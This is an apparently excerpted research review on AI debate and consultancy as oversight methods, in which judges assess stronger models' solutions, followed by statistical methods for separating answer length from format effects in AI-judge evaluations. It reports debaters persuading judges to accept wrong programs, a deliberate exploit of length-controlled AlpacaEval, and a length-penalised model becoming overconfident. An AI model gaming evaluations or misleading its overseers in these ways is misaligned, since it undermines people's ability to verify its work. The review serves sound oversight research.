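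In nearly every condition, the judge did at least as well when shown only the solutions as when also shown the speeches. The advantage over direct answering therefore came from the stronger model's solutions, not from its arguments. Debate was less accurate than the matching consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, equally accurate in 4 and more accurate in 1.

The worst result came from programming problems with two GPT-5 mini solutions. The judge's false acceptance rate was 30% with the programs alone, 39% with double consultancy and 90% with debate. When both programs were wrong, the judge's verdicts were right 62% of the time with consultancy and 11% with debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who sees two confident rivals answer each other's objections concludes that one must be right.

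Both formats show the judge two programs and two sets of speeches, so the main difference is whether the speakers can respond to each other. Letting them respond gave debate an advantage of at most a few points in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, but here it seems to have done serious harm.

The consultants' speeches changed 4.6% of the verdicts that the judge had reached from the programs alone. Debate changed 21%, and 76% of those changes reduced accuracy, so debate made about 16% of all verdicts worse. However, the false acceptance rates come from a minority of the rounds, because both programs were correct in 82% of them.

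### When a critic makes judges better

In the second study, which Elasky and colleagues published in May and which was mentioned earlier, a critic assesses a single solution. The model that wrote the solution, called the proposer, defends it, and the judge sees the full problem. Every format used the same solutions, so the comparisons measure the effect of adding speeches to a fixed answer.

The table gives results for programming problems with Qwen3.5-122B as proposer and critic. The measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. The standard instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example before deciding. The simpler instructions left this out.

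| What the judge saw | 35B judge, standard instructions | 35B judge, simpler instructions | 122B judge, standard instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 |
| Solution and proposer's defence | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 |
| Solution and critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 |

With the smaller judge and standard instructions, the critic's opening raised the score by 18.5 points, and the later speeches added nothing measurable. A developer who wants a verdict on one solution could therefore use a single critique instead of running a full debate.

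The critic's value also depended on how well the judge did without one. With the larger judge, the critic's opening added only 4.6 points, because that judge already did well when it saw only the solution. The simpler instructions raised the smaller judge's scores without a critic but hardly changed its scores with one. This reduced debate's advantage over consultancy from 14.0 points to 7.3, so about half of the original advantage came from instructions that had lowered the judge's scores in consultancy.

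Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of five model pairs and made no detectable difference in the other two. In the three pairs where debate did better, it lowered the false acceptance rate by 7 to 10 points and left the rate of rejecting correct solutions about the same.

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checks what the critic says. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges also checked less once a critic had spoken. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the solution itself in 67% to 82% of a sample of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. Five pairs are too few to establish the rule, particularly since each pair met either both conditions or neither.

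The May paper also tests whether debate scored higher only because it used a second speaker, by having two consultants each write and defend their own solution. With the 35B judge, the score was 0.717 with two consultants and 0.695 with one, which is not a significant difference. Doubling the amount of one-sided argument therefore helped little or not at all, while debate scored 0.833 in the main experiment.

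This is a useful control for the amount of text and computation, but it differs from the double consultancy of Arnesen and colleagues, in which the two consultants argued for opposite answers. Here the consultants could write equivalent programs and both be right, so the judge did not necessarily see a case against either one. The test therefore does not separate criticism from rebuttal. In a second pair of models, the extra consultant lowered the score from 0.694 to 0.638. Elasky and colleagues count this as a failure to close the gap to debate, but debate had no advantage over consultancy in that pair.

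### Why the two 2026 studies differ

The May paper attributes the 90% false acceptance rate to faulty specifications and tests in the programming benchmark. A review of the benchmark's 1,140 problems found flaws in 646. One problem required random values over a date range, including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January, both debaters' programs produced ten values. The test checked for nine, so both programs failed, and the judge's reasonable decision to accept them counted as a false acceptance.

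Such cases are most likely to appear where both programs fail, because strong models usually solve the problems that have sound tests. But the February report attributes the result to gullible judges, and its experiments already used a cleaned version of the benchmark. The faulty tests also applied to every format, so they could produce a gap between 39% and 90% only if debate made judges more willing to accept the mislabelled programs. This is possible, since the debaters may have persuaded the judge that their programs met the specification, and been right. Recalculating the February results using only the problems that the later review found sound would test this explanation.

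Another difference is that the February failure involved two rival solutions, while the May experiments used one solution and a critic. This cannot be the whole explanation, because debate also lost most of the February comparisons that used one solution. The May study also used different problems and mostly stronger models. Qwen3-4B, the only judge in both studies, did not benefit from debate in either, which fits the idea that the judge must be able to use the critic's argument for debate to help. Nobody has changed these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

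Both studies found that long exchanges add little. In the February study the solutions alone were enough, and in the May study the solution and one critique were enough. The results differ on whether the first critique helps, and that critique is also the part of a debate most likely to give the judge new information about the solution.

### A result that leaves two parts mixed

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 participants judge claims about COVID-19 before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. The study included 448 sessions of each.

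| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy, all sessions | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Consultancy, consultant right | 62% | 84% |
| Consultancy, consultant wrong | 61% | 37% |

The last two rows combine figures that the paper reports separately for consultants who agreed and who disagreed with the judge's first opinion. After the sessions, judges were 10.1 points more accurate with debate, but the debate group had started slightly ahead, so it improved by about 8 points more.

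The consultants moved judges about as far towards the wrong answer as towards the right one, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Debate prevented most of the harm. This could be because judges always saw a case for the correct answer, because each debater could expose weaknesses in the other's case, or both. We can't tell from the human study, which didn't test double consultancy, where judges hear both sides without rebuttals. If judges had been 69% accurate in that format, nearly all of debate's advantage would have come from hearing both sides, whereas at 61% the rebuttals would have been essential.

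The existing data could give a rough estimate of how much hearing both sides helps judges. A researcher could pair consultancy sessions in which different people judged the same claim and the consultants took opposite sides, then average the two final ratings. This would approximate ensembled consultancy, but it might overstate the benefit because averaging two people's ratings also cancels some of their individual errors.

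### Parts that depend on each other

Removing a component clearly measures its value only if that value does not depend on the other components. In an invented example, evidence and rebuttal together raise accuracy from 60% to 80% in two experiments.

| What the judge sees | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | 60% |
| Evidence only | 62% | 78% |
| Rebuttal only | 62% | 78% |
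| Both | 80% | 80% |

In experiment A, each part depends on the other. Removing either one reduces the total gain of 20 points by 18, so the two losses add up to more than the total gain. In experiment B, either part can substitute for the other. Removing one reduces the gain by only 2 points, so a researcher who removed them one at a time, and never both together, might wrongly conclude that neither matters.

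In the February study, for example, judges of visual puzzles with one GPT-5 mini solution were 72.6% accurate with debate and 78.0% accurate with consultancy. When the speakers instead wrote four versions of each speech and used the one with the highest score, accuracy rose to 80.1% with debate and fell to 75.0% with consultancy, reversing the ranking of the two formats.

Removing part of a format can also make the rest unnatural. Deleting the rebuttals from a finished debate keeps everything else the same, but the remaining speeches may refer to replies that the judge cannot see. Writing new speeches for a debate without rebuttals avoids this, but the openings may change too, because a debater who expects no reply can make claims that an opponent would have challenged.

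Judges may also do badly with a format because it is unfamiliar. Kenton and colleagues suspect that their AI judges' training favoured direct answering, because developers mostly train and test models on plain questions. A judge trained on debates might make better use of the same rebuttals.

Rebuttal could be valuable even when the judge ignores it. A debater trained against an opponent may learn to quote more evidence because debaters lose when they make unsupported claims. Removing the rebuttals after training would leave that evidence in place and make rebuttal look useless. To measure its full effect, a researcher would have to train one set of speakers with opponents and another without, then show judges only the opening speeches from each.

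## Crossed designs and statistical adjustment for length

A crossed design measures every combination of two features, so it can show whether the effect of one depends on the other. The earlier hypothetical comparison, between a table with five pieces of evidence and prose with two, covered only two of the four combinations. Suppose the researcher now also measures a table with two pieces of evidence and prose with five.

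| | 2 pieces of evidence | 5 pieces of evidence | Gain from more evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 70% | 78% | 8 points |
| Table | 75% | 80% | 5 points |
| Gain from the table | 5 points | 2 points | |

Replacing the short prose with the full table still raises accuracy by 10 points, but how much of that gain is attributed to structure depends on the order of the changes. If the structure changes first, the table accounts for 5 points and the added evidence for 5. If the evidence is added first, it accounts for 8 points and the table for 2. Both calculations are correct, so structure has no single share of the 10 points. Averaging them gives 3.5 points for structure and 6.5 for evidence, but the table's actual gain is 5 points with less evidence and 2 points with more.

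The table's advantage is 3 points smaller with five pieces of evidence than with two, a difference statisticians call an interaction. A developer may care more about the individual cells of the design. Adding evidence to the existing prose brings 8 of the 10 points, so the table may not be worth building.

Length still varies in this design. At 60 words per piece of evidence, the fuller prose would be 300 words long and the fuller table 260. Testing each version at two lengths would also separate the effect of length, but it would double the number of conditions from four to eight.

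### How many judgements it takes

Suppose the researcher wants an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. If *d* is the true difference and *p* is the accuracy in each condition, the number of independent judgements needed per condition is

7.84 × (sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the conditions compared) ÷ *d*².

The 7.84 is 2.8 squared. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant estimate, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors from zero (Gelman, 2023, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*).

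| Comparison | True difference | Judgements per condition |
|---|---|---|
| More evidence in prose (70% and 78%) | 8 points | about 470 |
| More evidence in a table (75% and 80%) | 5 points | about 1,090 |
| Table instead of prose, 5 pieces (78% and 80%) | 2 points | about 6,500 |
| Interaction (all four conditions) | 3 points | about 6,350 |

Detecting the interaction takes about 25,400 judgements in total, compared with 2,180 for the difference between 75% and 80%. The standard error of an interaction is twice that of an average effect because the estimate combines the random errors of four conditions. Gelman's factor of 16 also assumes that the interaction is half as large as the average effect. In this example it is almost as large (3 points compared with 3.5), so detecting it takes only about five times as many judgements as detecting the average effect.

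With 1,090 judgements in each of the four conditions, the researcher would have only about a 21% chance of detecting the interaction. Estimates that reached significance would average about 6.5 points, more than twice the true value. Gelman advises researchers in this position to accept the uncertainty instead of looking for significance. Here, that means reporting the interaction with its margin of error, about 5 points either way.

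### Repeated judges and problems

These figures assume that every judgement is independent, but most experiments ask each judge about several problems. A careful judge tends to be right repeatedly, so ten verdicts from one person carry less information than one verdict from each of ten people. If each judge gives *m* verdicts in one format, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the researcher needs

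1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

times as many verdicts. With ten verdicts per judge and a correlation of 0.05, the 1,090 judgements become about 1,580. If each judge instead uses both formats equally, differences in general skill cancel out, and slightly fewer than 1,090 may be enough.

Reusing the same problems across judges causes a similar difficulty, which adding more judges does not remove. Suppose the table's advantage varies between problems with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 50 problems, this variation alone gives the average advantage a standard error of 1.4 points. An 80% chance of detecting a 3-point effect requires a standard error below about 1.1, which takes at least 88 problems.

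Running an AI judge again on the same answers adds even less. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran AI judges ten times on identical material and ranked ten models by the results. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged responses to the 500 prompts of a test called Arena-Hard, any two runs disagreed on 4.9% of verdicts. The uncertainty from the limited number of prompts already made 6 of the 9 pairs of neighbouring models statistically indistinguishable, and adding the variation between runs did not change that number. Ten runs of an AI judge on 109 answers therefore produce 1,090 verdicts but far fewer independent judgements.

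### A regression with length in it

When a new experiment is impractical, researchers may try to remove the effect of length from existing data. One suitable model is

log-odds of a correct verdict = α + β × table + γ × log₂(words ÷ 120) + *u*(judge) + *v*(problem).

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of a correct verdict divided by the chance of a wrong one. The terms have the following meanings:

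- α sets the accuracy of an average judge on an average problem with 120 words of prose. A value of 0.85 corresponds to 70%.
- β is the difference between a table and prose of the same length. The variable "table" is 1 for a table and 0 for prose, so a β of 0.25 would raise 70% to 75%.
- γ is the effect of doubling the length. Using the logarithm treats a change from 100 to 200 words like one from 200 to 400, because 100 extra words probably matter less in a long answer.
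- *u* allows for some judges being more accurate than others.
- *v* allows for some problems being harder to judge than others.

The log-odds scale affects what counts as an interaction. If the table multiplied the odds of a correct verdict by the same amount at both levels of evidence, it would raise 78% to 82%, a gain of 4 points instead of 5. One point of the 3-point interaction therefore comes from the scale, because accuracy has less room to rise as it approaches 100%.

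A researcher can also model whether checkers accept an answer, instead of whether they judge it correctly. With separate length terms for correct and incorrect answers, the researcher can then tell whether checkers are more willing to accept longer answers or better at telling which of them are correct.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on AI ratings of requests by language learners, uses a similar approach with simulated data. Appropriate requests tend to be longer because polite explanations add words, so a fair rater should give longer requests somewhat higher scores. The tutorial therefore uses length to predict the gap between AI and human scores instead of the AI scores. The gap grew by 0.23 scale points for each standard deviation increase in length. A study of checkability can use the known correctness of each answer as the reference in place of human ratings.

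### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known adjustment for length dates from 2024. AlpacaEval is a test in which an AI judge compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues modelled the judge's choices as

chance of winning = logistic[θ + φ × tanh(Δ ÷ *s*) + ψ × *h*],

where the logistic function turns log-odds into a probability. θ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline. Δ is the difference in length between the two responses, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens at both ends, so very large differences in length have little additional effect. The last term allows for the difficulty of each instruction, *h*, which may affect the two models differently.

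After fitting the statistical model, they set its length term to zero, kept everything else, and averaged the predicted chances of winning over all the instructions. This average estimates how often the language model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's. The method requires no rewritten responses or new verdicts from the judge.

The adjustment generally moved models with short responses up the rankings and models with long ones down. The baseline's responses averaged 2,049 characters.

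| Model | Average length (characters) | Original win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | up 20 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | up 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | up 5 |
| Snorkel's version of Mistral | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | down 8 |

The scores also became harder to manipulate. Telling GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3% before adjustment, and between 41.9% and 51.6% after. The correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on user votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase was not quite significant (*p* = 0.07).

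Dubois and colleagues also found a way to exploit the adjustment. They cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about the same length. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness and predicted that the model would do well at full length. This raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the original figure.

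If concise responses lose because they omit something useful, the regression's estimated effect of length may include part of that loss.

### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) start from this problem in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They divide the quality a judge sees in a response into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties such as correctness and consistency, which they treat as independent of length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which they measure by its conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction. They assume that quality increases with the sum of the two.

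To test desirability, Hu and colleagues changed GPT-4's responses while trying to keep information mass about the same. Repeating a response three times added length but no information, and the repeated responses won less than half of their comparisons with the baseline. Biased, illogical and toxic responses also lost. To test information mass, they asked for concise or detailed responses, and the detailed ones won more often. They conclude that length affects preferences mainly because longer responses contain more information.

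The pasted responses are good evidence that this judge did not reward words alone, but the second test changed information and length together. The division is also a poor fit for checkability, because false details add to information mass just as true ones do, and neither part measures whether a judge can verify the answer.

Hu and colleagues also proposed AdapAlpaca, which compares responses of similar length instead of adjusting for length afterwards. GPT-4 wrote five baseline responses to each instruction, one in each 200-word range from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The judge compares each new response with the baseline in the same range. To evaluate the method, Hu and colleagues had people judge both the original and the length-matched pairs.

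| GPT-4's instructions | Human win rate, original pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Human win rate, matched pairs | AI judge's win rate, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

The length-controlled win rate is meant to predict what would happen at equal lengths, so human verdicts on the matched pairs are a fairer comparison than verdicts on the original pairs, which had unequal lengths. It differs from the matched-pair verdicts by about 6 points on average, compared with the 16 points on the original pairs that Hu and colleagues criticise. It still did worse than direct matching, particularly for the last set of responses, where it was off by 9.5 points.

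Matching has limits too, since responses of 210 and 390 words fall in the same range. GPT-4 also had to choose what to include at each length, so the method resembles a word budget more than a matched-content design.

### What followed the 2024 methods

Length adjustment was still common in 2026. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports Arena-Hard results with "style control", which removes the estimated effects of length and of formatting such as headings and lists. Style control lowered the win rates of models trained on open-ended prompts by 2.4 to 2.9 points but did not change their order. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses Arena-Hard's second version, whose built-in length adjustment estimates the effect of length together with the models' strengths. With this adjustment, one model's score on hard prompts fell from 20.4 to 17.3, leaving it 0.4 points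 ahead of its closest rival.

The effect of length may vary between judges, so using one length coefficient for all of them can be misleading. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether AI judges favour their own responses, fitted a separate length coefficient for each judge. The estimates of favouritism hardly changed, which is good evidence that length did not produce them.

The effect of length may also vary between problems. Extra words may be useful in an explanation of a proof but not in an answer that only needs to give a date. *One Bias After Another* criticises adjustments that use a single relationship for all instructions. Such an adjustment can remove the correlation between reward and length across a whole dataset but leave a positive or negative correlation among responses to the same instruction. The average strength of this remaining correlation was 0.116 after one such adjustment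 and 0.035 after the study's own method.

Suppressing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty for length. The model's responses became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer trivia questions correctly. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. A developer who trained a model to write explanations that score well after a length adjustment could similarly get short, confident explanations that judges accept too readily.

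### When adjustment gives the wrong answer

Adjusting for length requires formats whose lengths overlap. Suppose that prose answers run from 100 to 150 words and debates from 600 to 900. Every debate is longer than every prose answer, so the regression has to extend a trend beyond the data. A typical debate of 750 words is 2.6 doublings longer than a typical prose answer of 125. If debate is 10 points more accurate, the whole difference could be due to the format, if length has no effect, or to length, if each doubling adds 4 points. Lengths within each format span little more than half a doubling, so the data can hardly distinguish these possibilities.

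*MeditronFO* (2026) compares medical language models with the models they came from. In four comparisons, only 6 to 50 of the 516 questions had answers of similar length. A win rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points with 50 questions and about 20 with 6. Matching on length also changed some results. A version of EuroLLM had a win rate of 59.0% overall but only 45.5% when the answers were of similar length.

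Adjusting for length in two ways can show how much a conclusion depends on the method. Ayyagari compared pairs of models first using only responses of similar length, then with a regression that estimated preferences at zero length difference. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to Flash under the first method and Flash to Flash-Lite under the second. For another pair, all three judges preferred the model with longer responses under both methods, so length is unlikely to explain that preference.

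Adjusting for length can also make formats appear to differ when they don't. In this invented example, the two formats are equally checkable, but the table always adds 100 words.

| Problem | Prose length | Table length | Accuracy with either format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 words | 200 words | 90% |
| Hard | 200 words | 300 words | 60% |

If half of the problems are hard, judges are 75% accurate with both formats, and the unadjusted comparison correctly shows no difference. But at 200 words, the prose answers are all for hard problems and the tables are all for easy ones, so the table looks 30 points better. A regression on format and length gives the same false result. Hard problems have longer answers, so the regression treats the lower accuracy on them as an effect of length. It then adjusts the table's accuracy upward because tables are longer than prose.

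The error has two causes. Hard problems make answers both longer and harder to judge, so length appears harmful even though it has no effect. The format also changes the length, so comparing answers of equal length across formats means comparing problems of different difficulty. Random assignment does not prevent this, just as it did not prevent bias when researchers adjusted for judges' response times.

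Adding a term for each problem removes the difference in difficulty, but the regression still cannot separate the effect of the table from that of the extra words, because the table is always exactly 100 words longer within each problem. To separate them, the researcher needs short and long versions of each format for the same problem, which in practice means running the crossed experiment.

Even an accurate adjustment for length can mislead when the format needs the extra words. For a debate, the adjusted result is an estimate for a shorter debate that nobody has tested.

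### A worked check of length as a rival explanation

Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) used both regression and groups of similar length to test whether length could explain their results in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*. They studied AI models' confidence in their own answers, not judges' verdicts, but a format experiment could use the same checks.

Researchers gave seven models 21,500 multiple-choice questions and measured confidence as the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer. They then used a regression to identify phrases of one to five words that tended to appear in the reasoning when confidence was high. Telling the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly associated with high confidence reduced the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in most models.

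The instruction also made the reasoning considerably shorter, so length was a plausible rival explanation. Ozaki and colleagues first estimated how confidence changed with the natural logarithm of length. Most estimates were close to zero, and their signs differed between models. To interpret such an estimate, a researcher should multiply it by the actual change in log length. For example, if the reasoning became half as long, a coefficient of 0.02 would account for a change in confidence of only 1.4 percentage points.

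They then divided the reasoning into ten groups by length and compared average confidence with and without the instruction. The invented results below show how to read such a check when comparing the accuracy of two formats.

| Length | Length explains the difference | Length does not explain it | No difference to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–150 words | Prose 70%, table 70% | Prose 70%, table 80% | Prose 75%, table 75% |
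| 150–200 words | Prose 75%, table 75% | Prose 70%, table 80% | Prose 75%, table 75% |
| 200–250 words | Prose 80%, table 80% | Prose 70%, table 80% | Prose 75%, table 75% |

In the first case, the table scores higher overall only if more of its answers are long, while in the second it scores higher at every length.

Ozaki and colleagues found that average confidence was nearly the same at every length, both with and without the instruction. They conclude that length did not cause the changes in confidence. But this result resembles the last column of the table, where there is no difference to explain. If avoiding the phrases had lowered confidence for some reason other than length, confidence should have been lower within each length group.

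Changes in accuracy may explain part of the improvement in calibration. For a version of DeepSeek-R1 based on Qwen3, the calibration error fell from 19.8 to 16.6 points while accuracy rose from 75.9% to 82.6%. If the model was overconfident throughout, as the paper describes, its average confidence must have risen from about 96% to 99%. For Phi-4 mini, the error fell from 28.5 to 12.8 points while accuracy hardly changed, so its confidence probably fell. Combining the models in one set of groups could hide these opposite changes in confidence.

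Grouping by length has the same weakness as the 200-word comparison above. The instruction shortened the reasoning, so within a group of similar length, the responses written with the instruction may be to harder questions than those written without it.

Ozaki and colleagues also told the models to avoid randomly chosen phrases. Calibration and accuracy got worse in all seven models, so restricting wording alone does not explain the improvement. A further control could name no phrases and instead ask the models to shorten their reasoning to the average length under the original instruction. If confidence changed by the same amount, shorter reasoning would be enough to explain the effect.
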